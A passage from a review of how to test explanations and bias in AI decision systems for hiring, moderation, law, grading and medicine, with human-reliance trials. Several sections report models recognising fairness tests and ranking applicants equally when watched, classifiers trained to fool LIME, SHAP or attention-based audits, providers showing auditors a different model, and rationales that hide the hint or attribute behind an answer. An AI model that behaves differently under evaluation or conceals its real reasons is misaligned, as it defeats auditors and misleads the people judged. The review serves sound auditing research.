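The result also depends on which output the tester measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in twelve versions. The estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, whereas most of the models Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews. The studies used different prompts and partly different models, but an employer that uses one model for both tasks should test it on both.

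It is hard to change only the name in a CV comparison. In the main comparison by Keita and colleagues, the male versions also described the applicant in words such as "decisive", and the female ones in words such as "empathetic". A recruiter might legitimately respond to that difference. A follow-up with 300 CVs therefore varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, and the male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Where these details had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the original gap.

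Tan and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with hobbies and clubs, since membership of a robotics club, for example, may be relevant to a technical job. Across their 18 models, CVs with clues suggesting Chinese and Caucasian men generally ranked highest, and those suggesting Malay and Indian women ranked near the bottom. A test in which the CVs differed only in the stated language provides stronger evidence, because none of the adverts required a particular language. The Chinese-associated CV won most often in all four models tested.

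Models can also recognise a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, lists of four applications that were identical except for the names. The models ranked the applications equal every time, and did the same when only a hobby differed. When asked the purpose of either kind of list, they usually answered that it was a fairness test. Equal rankings of nearly identical applications are therefore poor evidence of how a model ranks real applicants.

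To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed stronger and weaker applications in each list and rotated the names, so that every racial group appeared equally often with each quality of application and in each position. Only 2% of the models' open answers then mentioned a fairness test. Across hiring, lending and medical triage, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places, at least as much as any racial difference they measured. A tester who doesn't rotate the order could therefore mistake the effect of position for racial bias.

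They also planted artificial disparities to see what the test could detect, much as a planted shortcut tests an attribution method. The test recovered 0.48 of a planted difference of 0.50, but couldn't distinguish the smallest differences from zero. In hiring, extra data ruled out a ranking penalty larger than about 0.05 places. The results for lending and triage don't rule out larger penalties.

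Even a well-designed paired test covers only the clues someone thought to change. It also can't show that a neutral-looking rule affects one group more than another. If a model marks down career breaks, it will lower the scores of the male and female versions of a CV equally, although more women than men may have such breaks.

### Identity terms and dialect in moderation

In moderation, a word such as "Muslim" can legitimately matter because hate speech is often defined by whom it targets. A model goes wrong when it reacts to the word in a harmless sentence. Identity terms can become false signals of toxicity when they appear disproportionately often in abusive training examples, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they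 often relied on terms such as "black". The services flagged too many replies that opposed hate speech and missed too much hate speech expressed in coded language.

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether attributions can reveal a model's reliance on identity terms. For each comment, they recorded how much attribution the identity term received, then replaced it with a term for another group and measured how far the model's probability moved. Deletion and the length of the gradient vector worked best. For race-related comments classified by Qwen3-4B, the probability moved by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the half with larger gradient scores and 0.09 points in the other half. Part of this difference may be between uncertain and certain predictions, since when a probability is already close to 0 or 1, the gradient is small and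 changing a word has little effect.

Attributions were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. No attribution method consistently matched the paired measure computed on a separate set of comments, and the paired measure usually took less computation. The attribution scores also required a list of identity terms, and anyone with such a list can swap the terms directly. Attributions are more useful for finding terms missing from the list.

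Heat maps are poorly suited to detecting the influence of dialect. Dialect shows in grammar and spelling throughout a text, so each token may get only a little credit even when the total effect on the output is large. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reviews research in which classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators labelled fewer such tweets offensive when they were told the likely dialect, so part of the problem was in the training labels.

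A paired test can change the dialect of the whole text. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that models given texts in African American or Standard American English suggested less prestigious jobs for the writers of African American English, even though the prompts did not mention race. Rewriting a text in another dialect can also change its tone, so people who know both dialects should check the pairs.

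### Comparing models with lawyers

In court-judgment prediction, lawyers can mark the facts that ought to count. Most of this research uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021) introduced models that select paragraphs of a case as the rationale for their predictions. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) ranks paragraphs by integrated gradients and measures how many of the top-ranked paragraphs were also chosen by legal experts. It sets negative token scores to zero, so the ranking leaves out facts that counted against the prediction.

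Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, compared faithfulness scores with a lawyer's opinion. They trained a model to predict whether a court had found a violation (F1 score 0.77) and extracted evidence with two methods, MaRC and ISR. MaRC got the best scores for sufficiency (0.61, compared with 0.25 for random text) and comprehensiveness (0.78, compared with 0.45). But a legal expert who read only the extracted text from ten cases found that, in seven cases for MaRC and nine for ISR, the text neither supported a violation nor was enough to establish one.

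Much of the highlighted text consisted of broken fragments such as "sold the" or part of a date. Another expert, who marked evidence for comparison, chose whole paragraphs or long continuous passages. The model may have relied on such fragments, in which case its predictions have little to do with law. But MaRC searches for text that is both sufficient and comprehensive, and ISR chooses the text whose removal changes the output most, so their good scores result partly from how they select text. When the researchers removed the highlighted words and retrained the model, neither method performed best.

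In one case against Russia, two of the fragments contained "moscow", which suggests a possible improper influence. If violations are more common in cases against some countries, a model could learn to use place names instead of the facts. To test this, someone could replace the places and nationalities in many cases with those of another member state and check whether the predictions change.

### Explanations supplied by the party under audit

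Explanations can mislead by accident, but a company that sells a biased screening model also has a reason to produce explanations that hide the bias. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers that decided real cases purely by race or sex but showed no such bias on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations pointed to harmless features. The experiments used tables of data about defendants, communities and borrowers, but the method may also work on CVs, because deleting words from a CV also produces recognisably artificial inputs.

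Attention can also be manipulated. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows that a model can be trained to produce attention weights that may deceive an auditor. Training meant to reduce bias can have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues trained models to rely less on identity terms, attention became much less useful for finding the unfair predictions that remained, although deletion and gradient length still worked.

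A company can mislead an auditor without altering its model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that because no single explanation is correct, the company can choose one that nobody can contest. For the invented CV, the company could truthfully report that deleting the name changed nothing. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes the same risk for explanations that show applicants what change would have altered the decision. If several are valid, the company can pick one that leaves out the sensitive attribute.

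An auditor should treat a provider's explanations as leads. An attribution map that highlights a woman's name is worth investigating because the company had no reason to invent it, but a map that shows no improper influence is very weak evidence of fairness.

The auditor can instead run paired tests, using the customer interface to submit realistic applications that the company hasn't seen. Even then, according to *Fairness Auditing* (2026), a company can present one model for inspection and deploy another that gives the same results only on the inspected cases. Larger audits reduce the scope for this but can't eliminate it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) reviews cryptographic proofs that verify fairness on data received during deployment, though these typically need the provider's cooperation. A simpler partial safeguard is to keep auditing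 after approval by mixing new test cases into ordinary traffic and resubmitting a sample of past cases to see whether the answers still match.

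## Testing explanations with the people who use them

Even when highlights are faithful to an exam board's scorer and fit its rubric, teachers may still approve the same wrong grades as before. The highlights are useful if teachers accept right grades and reject wrong ones more often than they would with the grade alone. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, as opposed to over-reliance (accepting a wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting a right one).

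Trust and satisfaction are easier to measure, but they don't show whether an explanation helps people catch a model's mistakes. A teacher who trusts a scoring model more will probably accept more of its grades, including the wrong ones. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* argues that clinicians' trust should be appropriate, which may not mean high. It cites a review in which explanations sometimes raised trust, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect.

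Counting how often people agree with wrong outputs can mislead too, because some people would have made the same mistake alone. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes how to address this by recording each person's judgement before and after they see the output. Researchers can then report how often people correct a mistake after seeing a right output, and how often they keep a correct judgement after seeing a wrong one.

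### A study with half the answers wrong

Pafla and colleagues tested nine displays with 136 people, about 15 for each display. Each person judged eight answers to questions about short Wikipedia passages. Four were right and four wrong, but participants didn't know the proportion. The answers came from BERT, an older language model, or from other people, but the researchers told everyone that the answers came from AI.

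Participants accepted 515 of the 544 right answers, but also 261 of the 544 wrong ones, nearly half. The study tested the displays on two sets of questions, so the percentages are comparable only within a set.

| Questions | Display | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| First set | Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| First set | No explanation | 79.2% |
| First set | Conservative LRP, another gradient-based method | 72.5% |
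| First set | Highlights made by people | 71.9% |
| First set | Only the answer highlighted | 71.7% |
| Second set | Written explanations by people | 76.7% |
| Second set | No explanation | 72.5% |
| Second set | Written explanations by ChatGPT | 67.5% |
| Second set | Supporting text copied from the passage | 67.5% |

The differences were not significant in either set. Participants rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients on a five-point scale, but they judged fewer answers correctly with the human highlights. Part of the accuracy gap may be due to the answers, because the wrong answers in the human-highlights group were people's mistakes and those in the integrated-gradients group were BERT's.

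Pafla and colleagues speculate that integrated gradients did well because they were not very helpful, which made people read the passage more carefully. Participants did take longer with integrated gradients than with human highlights. If the speculation is right, almost any confusing display might have worked equally well.

People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.38 between trust and accuracy. But half of the AI's answers in this study were wrong, which favours distrustful people. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people who accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as in this study would judge 90.4% of answers correctly, compared with 90% if they accepted everything. Distrust might not help at that error rate, so a trial has to report results for right and wrong outputs separately.

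#### Explanation confirmation bias

Pafla and colleagues suggest that people judge a heat map by whether it marks the words they would have marked themselves. The researchers call this explanation confirmation bias, and noticed it in themselves while preparing the study. They thought a map was good when it matched their expectations and were disappointed when it didn't, though neither reaction depended on how BERT had reached its answer.

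This bias could do harm in grading. Suppose a teacher misreads an ironic paragraph as the student's real opinion, and the scoring model makes the same mistake. Highlights on that paragraph will seem to confirm the teacher's reading. The bias also favors overlap with graders' own words, which is weak evidence that a score is right.

The evidence for the bias is indirect. Participants rated human highlights as better than integrated gradients only when the answer was right, which suggests that they shared an idea of which words should be highlighted. The researchers didn't ask them beforehand which words they expected.

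Their advice to designers is "Do not call saliency maps explanations". They recommend offering the maps as a way to explore a text and encouraging users to check the output thoroughly. They also note that passages of up to 175 words may have been too short for highlights to help much. Highlights might be more useful to someone searching a ten-page hospital record.

### How readers misread highlights

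Readers can also misjudge how much importance a highlight is meant to convey. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews, with the words coloured at random strengths. The participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, which gave 7,500 ratings in total.

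People's ratings of a word's importance should have depended only on the strength of its colour, but they also depended on the word's length, frequency and capitalisation, the length of the sentence, and how many sentences the person had already seen. Short words seemed less important to people than their colour indicated, so readers of a clinical note may underestimate a word like "no".

Showing the scores as bars instead of colours removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted misreadings reduced the drift in ratings over the session.

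*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) shows that a word's neighbours also affect how important it seems. In the study, 100 people rated the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences, some coloured by random scores and some by SHAP values. Word length, capital letters and position in the session again affected the ratings. With random scores, a strong colour on the preceding word could make a word seem more important if the two formed a common phrase, such as "New York", and less important if they didn't. Neighbours also distorted the ratings with SHAP values, but in a different pattern.

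Jacovi and colleagues question whether programs should display importance word by word. Highlighting whole phrases or sentences would avoid splitting phrases such as "New York", but neither study tested this, and a long sentence would still have a larger coloured area than a short one. Both studies used crowdworkers, so it is unclear how much training would help.

### Judgements before and after advice

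In Yao's (2026) master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, 70 people judged whether each of 25 short news items was true or fake, saw advice in one of five displays, and judged the item again. The advice came from a language model trained to detect fake news and was wrong for 10 of the items, a deliberately high rate. Word highlights in the displays showed SHAP values.

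| Display | Final accuracy | Ended with the wrong advice | Switched to the wrong advice | Ended with the right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 73.4% | | | |
| Advice and the model's confidence | 70.6% | 60.7% | 32.1% | 91.4% |
| The same, with all highlights | 70.0% | 61.4% | 32.9% | 91.0% |
| The same, with highlights revealed three at a time | 73.1% | 58.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% |
| Highlights in steps, with a warning that the model may fail | 71.7% | 52.1% | 27.1% | 87.6% |

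Ordinary highlights made almost no difference. On the 140 occasions when people saw them with wrong advice, 86 final judgements matched the advice. In 40 of these cases the person had already held the wrong opinion. In the other 46 the person had switched from the correct answer, which was nearly half of the cases that began with a correct answer. Recording only final judgements would have made all 86 look like over-reliance.

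Revealing the highlights in steps may make people less likely to switch to wrong advice, but the evidence is inconclusive. After adjustment for differences between people and items, the odds of switching were 0.71 times those with ordinary highlights (95% interval 0.40 to 1.27). People also spent longer on the stepwise display (a median of 7.8 seconds, compared with 4.0), so the extra time may have helped more than the highlights did. People who saw the warning also followed right advice less often, possibly because of it.

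Confidence rose by 5.1 points out of 100 with advice alone and by 8.1 with ordinary highlights, although accuracy fell in both cases.

### Trials with clinicians, lawyers and graders

Expertise reduces over-reliance but doesn't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

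A 2023 American trial tested whether explanations can protect clinicians from such mistakes. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, and half of the clinicians also saw image highlights showing what the model had responded to.

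| AI advice | Change in accuracy without highlights | Change with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased models, the highlights recovered about 2.3 points, which was not significant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the highlights pointed to irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians therefore had the information they needed to distrust the models, but mostly did not benefit from it.

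The trial tested highlights on images, and clinicians may find it easier to recognise an irrelevant phrase than an irrelevant patch of an X-ray. The 95% interval for the benefit ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a useful benefit from even image highlights can't be ruled out. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a smaller study with a similar result, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw highlights. The gain from adding highlights was not statistically significant.

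Trials with clinical text tend to compare a whole AI tool with ordinary work, which doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* reports a 13-week randomised trial with ten certified coders, in which AI assistance significantly reduced coding time without loss of accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* describes a randomised trial with coders in Norway and Sweden, designed to measure whether an AI tool saves time and improves coding quality. To find out what highlights contribute, a hospital would have to give some coders the same tool with the highlights switched off.

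The closest test of text highlights with trained readers comes from law. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recruited people with degrees in administration and law to check statements against confidentiality agreements. They had at most seven minutes for each. One group could see the model's answer and its confidence. Another group then also saw the words that a gradient method ranked highest, and could revise its judgement. Both groups received feedback after each decision.

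| Group | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| The same, with highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% |

People who saw highlights were right slightly more often when the model was right and less often when it was wrong. The model seldom made mistakes, so the second comparison rests on few cases and is at most a hint of over-reliance. Both groups did worse than the model alone.

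In a follow-up, the researchers told participants that the model was probably wrong about the statements being checked. Participants still found the highlights useful for locating the relevant clause. The model had often identified the right evidence but produced the wrong answer from it. Highlights can't reveal that kind of error, which is likely to be common in grading.

There is less evidence about essay scoring. *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, presented at a 2026 education conference, found that explaining the SHAP mechanism to learners significantly increased their trust in a language model's essay scores. Higher trust is good when the score is right, but it may also stop students from asking for a second opinion on a wrong score. Zeng and colleagues' comparison of graders did measure accuracy, but was too small to detect a modest benefit.

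### Where explanations helped

The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from explanations written in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help. The other three saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

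Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Some of this advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis.

Seeing GPT-4's reasoning still raised the odds of a correct diagnosis, to about 1.7 times those with the diagnosis alone, after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. On cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the group shown the reasoning scored 94.0% and the group shown only the diagnosis scored 89.6%, but the difference was not significant.

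Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4% of cases with the reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. The benefit of reasoning may have come mainly from better advice and from making correct diagnoses easier to accept. With the list of five diagnoses, radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion in 80% of such cases, so a longer explanation can also make over-reliance worse.

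In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) found a benefit for lay readers. 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists rated eight news items with a simulated AI system that mislabelled two of them. Crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.82 with AI help, and written explanations helped them most. Journalists' accuracy stayed at about 0.88 in every condition. Highlights and written explanations raised crowdworkers' trust, and crowdworkers followed the two wrong labels more often than journalists did.

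These explanations were better than most that a real system would produce. The researchers placed the highlights by hand, and the written explanations could include facts from professional fact-checkers that weren't in the news item. Readers may have benefited more from these extra facts, which an attribution can't supply, than from learning why the system gave its rating.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them more willing to accept it would have improved their accuracy.

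### Designing a trial

An exam board or hospital that wants to know whether its highlights help should test them with the people who will use them. Journalists and crowdworkers reacted differently to the same displays, so testing with crowdworkers is a poor substitute for testing with examiners.

These tests also need suitable texts, which few existing datasets provide. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues checked 53 English datasets made for research on explanations. Only 17 had a real use, realistic texts and a task difficult enough for people to want help. Of those, only four also involved more than a low risk and had no quality problems. The four cover medical evidence, scientific claims, confidentiality agreements and Indian legal documents, so an exam board will probably have to use its own past essays, and a hospital its own records.

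The trial should assign people to groups at random and keep each person in one group, because someone who has learned from the highlights what to look for may apply it to later essays without them. Four groups would be informative:

| Group | Display | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | The grade and the model's confidence | Baseline |
| Highlights | The same, with the real attributions | Shows whether highlights help |
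| Placebo | The same, with equally many sentences highlighted at random | Shows whether it matters which sentences are highlighted |
| Keyword search | The same, with the sentences closest in wording to the rubric | Shows whether attribution is better than a simple search |

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suggest a version of the keyword search as a strong baseline. The placebo group is needed because highlights can change behaviour just by slowing people down. If real and placebo highlights improve on the output alone by the same amount, the board could get that benefit more simply by making examiners wait before they accept a grade. A trial with placebo highlights should use past cases, so that no student or patient is affected.

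Each examiner should grade an essay alone, then see the display and decide again. Examiners should also be able to answer "I don't know", because in real work they can refer a difficult essay to a colleague, and forcing them to decide makes over-reliance look greater than it is.

The wrong outputs should be mistakes the model actually makes, including some that result from shortcuts. If a scoring model rewards padding, faithful highlights on the padding may help the examiner notice the problem. If the researchers instead replace some right grades with wrong ones, the highlights still explain the original grades and can't show why the new ones are wrong.

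People who haven't seen the model's output should establish the right answers and check the hard cases twice. One of the researchers in the confidentiality-agreement study reviewed 29 of the model's supposed errors, and in 11 of them the official answer seemed wrong.

#### Weighing the errors

Accuracy treats all errors as equal, but an unnoticed wrong diagnosis can do more harm than a second look at a right one. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers decide which to accept:

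| | Output only | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50 | 60 |
| Right outputs rejected | 45 | 18 |
| Total errors | 95 | 78 |
| Harm, if accepting a wrong output is five times as bad | 295 | 318 |

The highlights reduce the number of errors but increase the harm. They are worth having only if accepting a wrong output is less than 2.7 times as bad as rejecting a right one. The hospital should decide how much worse it considers the first mistake before the trial, because it could otherwise choose a ratio that favours the tool it has already bought. In diagnosis, it should also weigh missed diseases and false alarms separately, since accepting a wrong output can cause either.

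#### How many people to recruit

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference between the groups' average results, in standard deviations. The number 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

Pafla and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which adding explanations to AI assistance had a benefit as small as 0.07 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take about 3,200 people in each group (2 × 7.84 / 0.0049). A study with 15 people per group can reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation or more. The lack of significant differences in Pafla and colleagues' study is therefore very weak evidence that the displays were equally good.

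No hospital can recruit thousands of radiologists, but it can ask each one to judge more cases. Suppose reviewers reject about half of all wrong outputs, their true rejection rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the hospital wants to detect an improvement of 5 points. The trial needs about 170 reviewers per group if each sees 10 wrong outputs, because chance makes individual results very noisy, but only about 55 per group if each sees 40.

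If a model has a 10% error rate, reviewers must judge about 400 outputs to see 40 wrong ones. Researchers can save time by including a higher share of wrong outputs and then weighting the results to match the real error rate. But reviewers who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so it would be sensible to show some of them outputs at the real error rate and compare the two groups.

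The hospital should also decide in advance the smallest benefit that would justify the highlights. If it wants at least 5 points and the 95% interval runs from −1 to 3, it can drop the highlights with some confidence. If the interval runs from −3 to 7, the result is not significant either, but the trial was too small to tell whether the highlights are worth having.

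## Choosing between attributions and other kinds of explanation

If highlights don't help in a trial, an exam board or hospital can try another kind of explanation. Some alternatives can show a student what highlights can't, such as that the essay has no conclusion or what change would have earned a 5, but they can also mislead in ways that highlights don't.

### Reasons written by the model

The easiest alternative is to ask the model to explain its output in words. The rationale is readable and can mention an omission or a contradiction between two paragraphs. But the model generates it like any other text, so the stated reasons may not be the ones that influenced the grade or diagnosis.

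*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam dataset. Without hints, the models got 86% to 92% right. When the researchers added a hint that named a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. When an explanation left out the hint, a doctor would have read medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint.

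The researchers also tested individual reasoning steps by blanking out the matching part of the question and asking again. The answer changed for only about 10% of steps. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six other models, using 150 questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and removing one of them from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21.2% when the original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

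These low rates are weaker evidence than the hints. A medical case usually contains several clues to the right diagnosis, so removing one may change nothing, as with the two clues in the CV. When a model is unsure, almost any edit can change its answer, and so can repeating the same question. OpenBioLLM, one of the six models, gave its usual answer in only 73% of repeated runs. If the deletion test used the same settings, about 27% of its answers would have differed without any deletion, and its rate in the test was 28%. For MedGemma the figures were 4% and 23%, so chance can't explain all the changes. In the worked example, one supposedly causal concept is DiGeorge syndrome, which doesn't appear in the printed case, so it is unclear what the program removed. A better test would remove all the clues to a conclusion together and compare the result with repeated runs of the unchanged question.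 Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise warn against treating a single run as decisive.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a more practical question: does a rationale help someone predict what the model will do next? They showed a second model a short profile, such as a heart patient's, with the first model's yes-or-no answer. The second model then predicted the first one's answer for a slightly different profile, with and without the rationale. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the rationale achieved:

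gain = (accuracy with rationale − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 recent models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. They were highest for diabetes and lowest for moral dilemmas.

Most of this benefit didn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's rationale with one from a different model that had given the same answer, 88% to 95% of the gain remained. Rationales also misled all five predicting models in 5% to 15% of cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and its rationale was that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were reversed, its answer was to swerve. The rationale hid the influence of sex, which an auditor would be looking for.

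*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* describes an attempt to bring rationales closer to attributions. The researchers computed how much each word of a question influenced the model's answer, then how much it influenced the rationale, and compared the two rankings. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of multiple-choice questions, with attributions from LIME, the average correlation was 0.18. The best of five rationales averaged 0.31 and the worst 0.05. Training the model to prefer the better ones raised the average to 0.21, with little change in answer accuracy.

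The improvement mostly disappeared when the researchers measured it with an attribution method other than the one used in training. The measure also doesn't account for what the rationale says. Suppose the word "female" strongly influences both a diagnosis and the sentence "The patient's sex played no part." This would count as agreement, although the sentence is false.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends judging faithfulness separately from correctness and completeness. It found no clinical study that compared a model's stated reasoning with its internal activity. Researchers have made that comparison only for general-purpose tasks. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that tools for translating internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors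 the company runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Scorers built from named parts

A developer can also design the scorer so that part of the explanation is true by construction. Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EssayCBM*, trained a model to give each essay eight scores: thesis clarity, use of evidence, organisation, grammar, vocabulary, sentence variety, critical thinking and fluency. A second component computes the grade from these scores alone, a design called a concept bottleneck. A missing thesis can show up as a low score for thesis clarity, and a teacher who disagrees with a concept score can change it and see the new grade at once.

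*REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea with a step that corrects for noise in the concept scores. *Explainable Writing Scores via Fine-grained, LLM-Generated Features* (Bruno and Becker, 2025) uses an even simpler formula. A language model scored eighth-grade students' stories on five subtraits, components of a broader writing skill, and the formula took a weighted sum of those scores.

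The table compares these scorers with ordinary ones. The last row gives averages over six writing prompts.

| Scorer with named parts | Measure | Ordinary scorer | With named parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EssayCBM, based on BERT | Accuracy | 80.7% | 81.1% |
| EssayCBM, based on RoBERTa | Accuracy | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| REC-CBM, based on RoBERTa, school essays | Accuracy | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Five subtraits scored by GPT-4o mini | Kappa | 0.91 | 0.81 |

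The concept bottlenecks lost little or no accuracy, but they were compared with older models of the same size. The subtrait scorer was compared with systems that Pearson, the testing company where Bruno and Becker work, uses in real exams, and it performed clearly worse.

In return, anyone can inspect the weights. With GPT-4o mini, narrative technique got 34% of the weight on average, establishing the context 24%, transitions 17%, the conclusion 16% and precise description 8%. If a formula used these weights on a scale from 0 to 4, improving a conclusion from 0 to 3 would raise the score by 0.48. With Gemma 7B, precise description got 47% and the conclusion 1%, and a writing teacher with no training in machine learning could see that something was wrong with those weights.

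#### Whether a part measures what its name says

The formula shows how the part scores produce the grade, but not how the model produced those scores. In EssayCBM, Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the concept scores used for training, and Chaudhary and colleagues leave checking agreement with teachers to future work. Bruno and Becker also had no human subtrait scores.

Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation*, compared GPT-4o mini with people on 225 pieces of explanatory writing. For the concluding statement, the kappa between two experts was 0.675, but between the model and an expert it was only 0.325. The model gave a 0 to just 14% of the texts that experts scored 0 for the conclusion. When a text had no conclusion, the expert highlighted nothing, while the model highlighted every paragraph. A student could easily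 be told that the missing conclusion was fine. Bruno and Becker used a different genre and rubric, but their most accurate formula used conclusion scores from the same model.

Training can also change what a concept score means. EssayCBM learns its concepts and grades together, so training favors concept scores that capture anything that predicts the grade. If long essays get higher grades, the "vocabulary" score may come to reflect length. REC-CBM avoids this source of distortion by training the concept scores separately and freezing them before it learns the grade.

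Zhao and colleagues also simulated a teacher who overrides concept scores. Replacing the scores with wrong values cut accuracy by 30 to 45 percentage points, while the correct values left it about the same or slightly better. They present this contrast as evidence of faithfulness, but it confirms that the grade depends on the concept scores, which the design already guaranteed. About 36% of the concept predictions for school essays were wrong, but the experiment replaced the ones about which the model was most confident, and many of those were probably right already. It therefore doesn't show whether correcting a mistaken concept score will usually produce a more accurate grade.

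A name such as "organisation" may not mean the same thing throughout a dataset. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Holistic Scores* that it can refer to different qualities in essays written for different prompts, so they restricted their study to one prompt.

The most direct check is to have trained people score the same parts. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, report that the features their scorer extracts align well with those from human annotators doing the same task. A board can also cut the conclusion from good essays and see whether the conclusion score falls much more than the others. Comparing two models is less convincing. Scores from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.68 to 0.76 on the same subtraits, but this may only mean that both models gave good essays high scores for everything. Their scores should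 agree more on the same subtrait than across different ones, and Bruno and Becker don't report that comparison.

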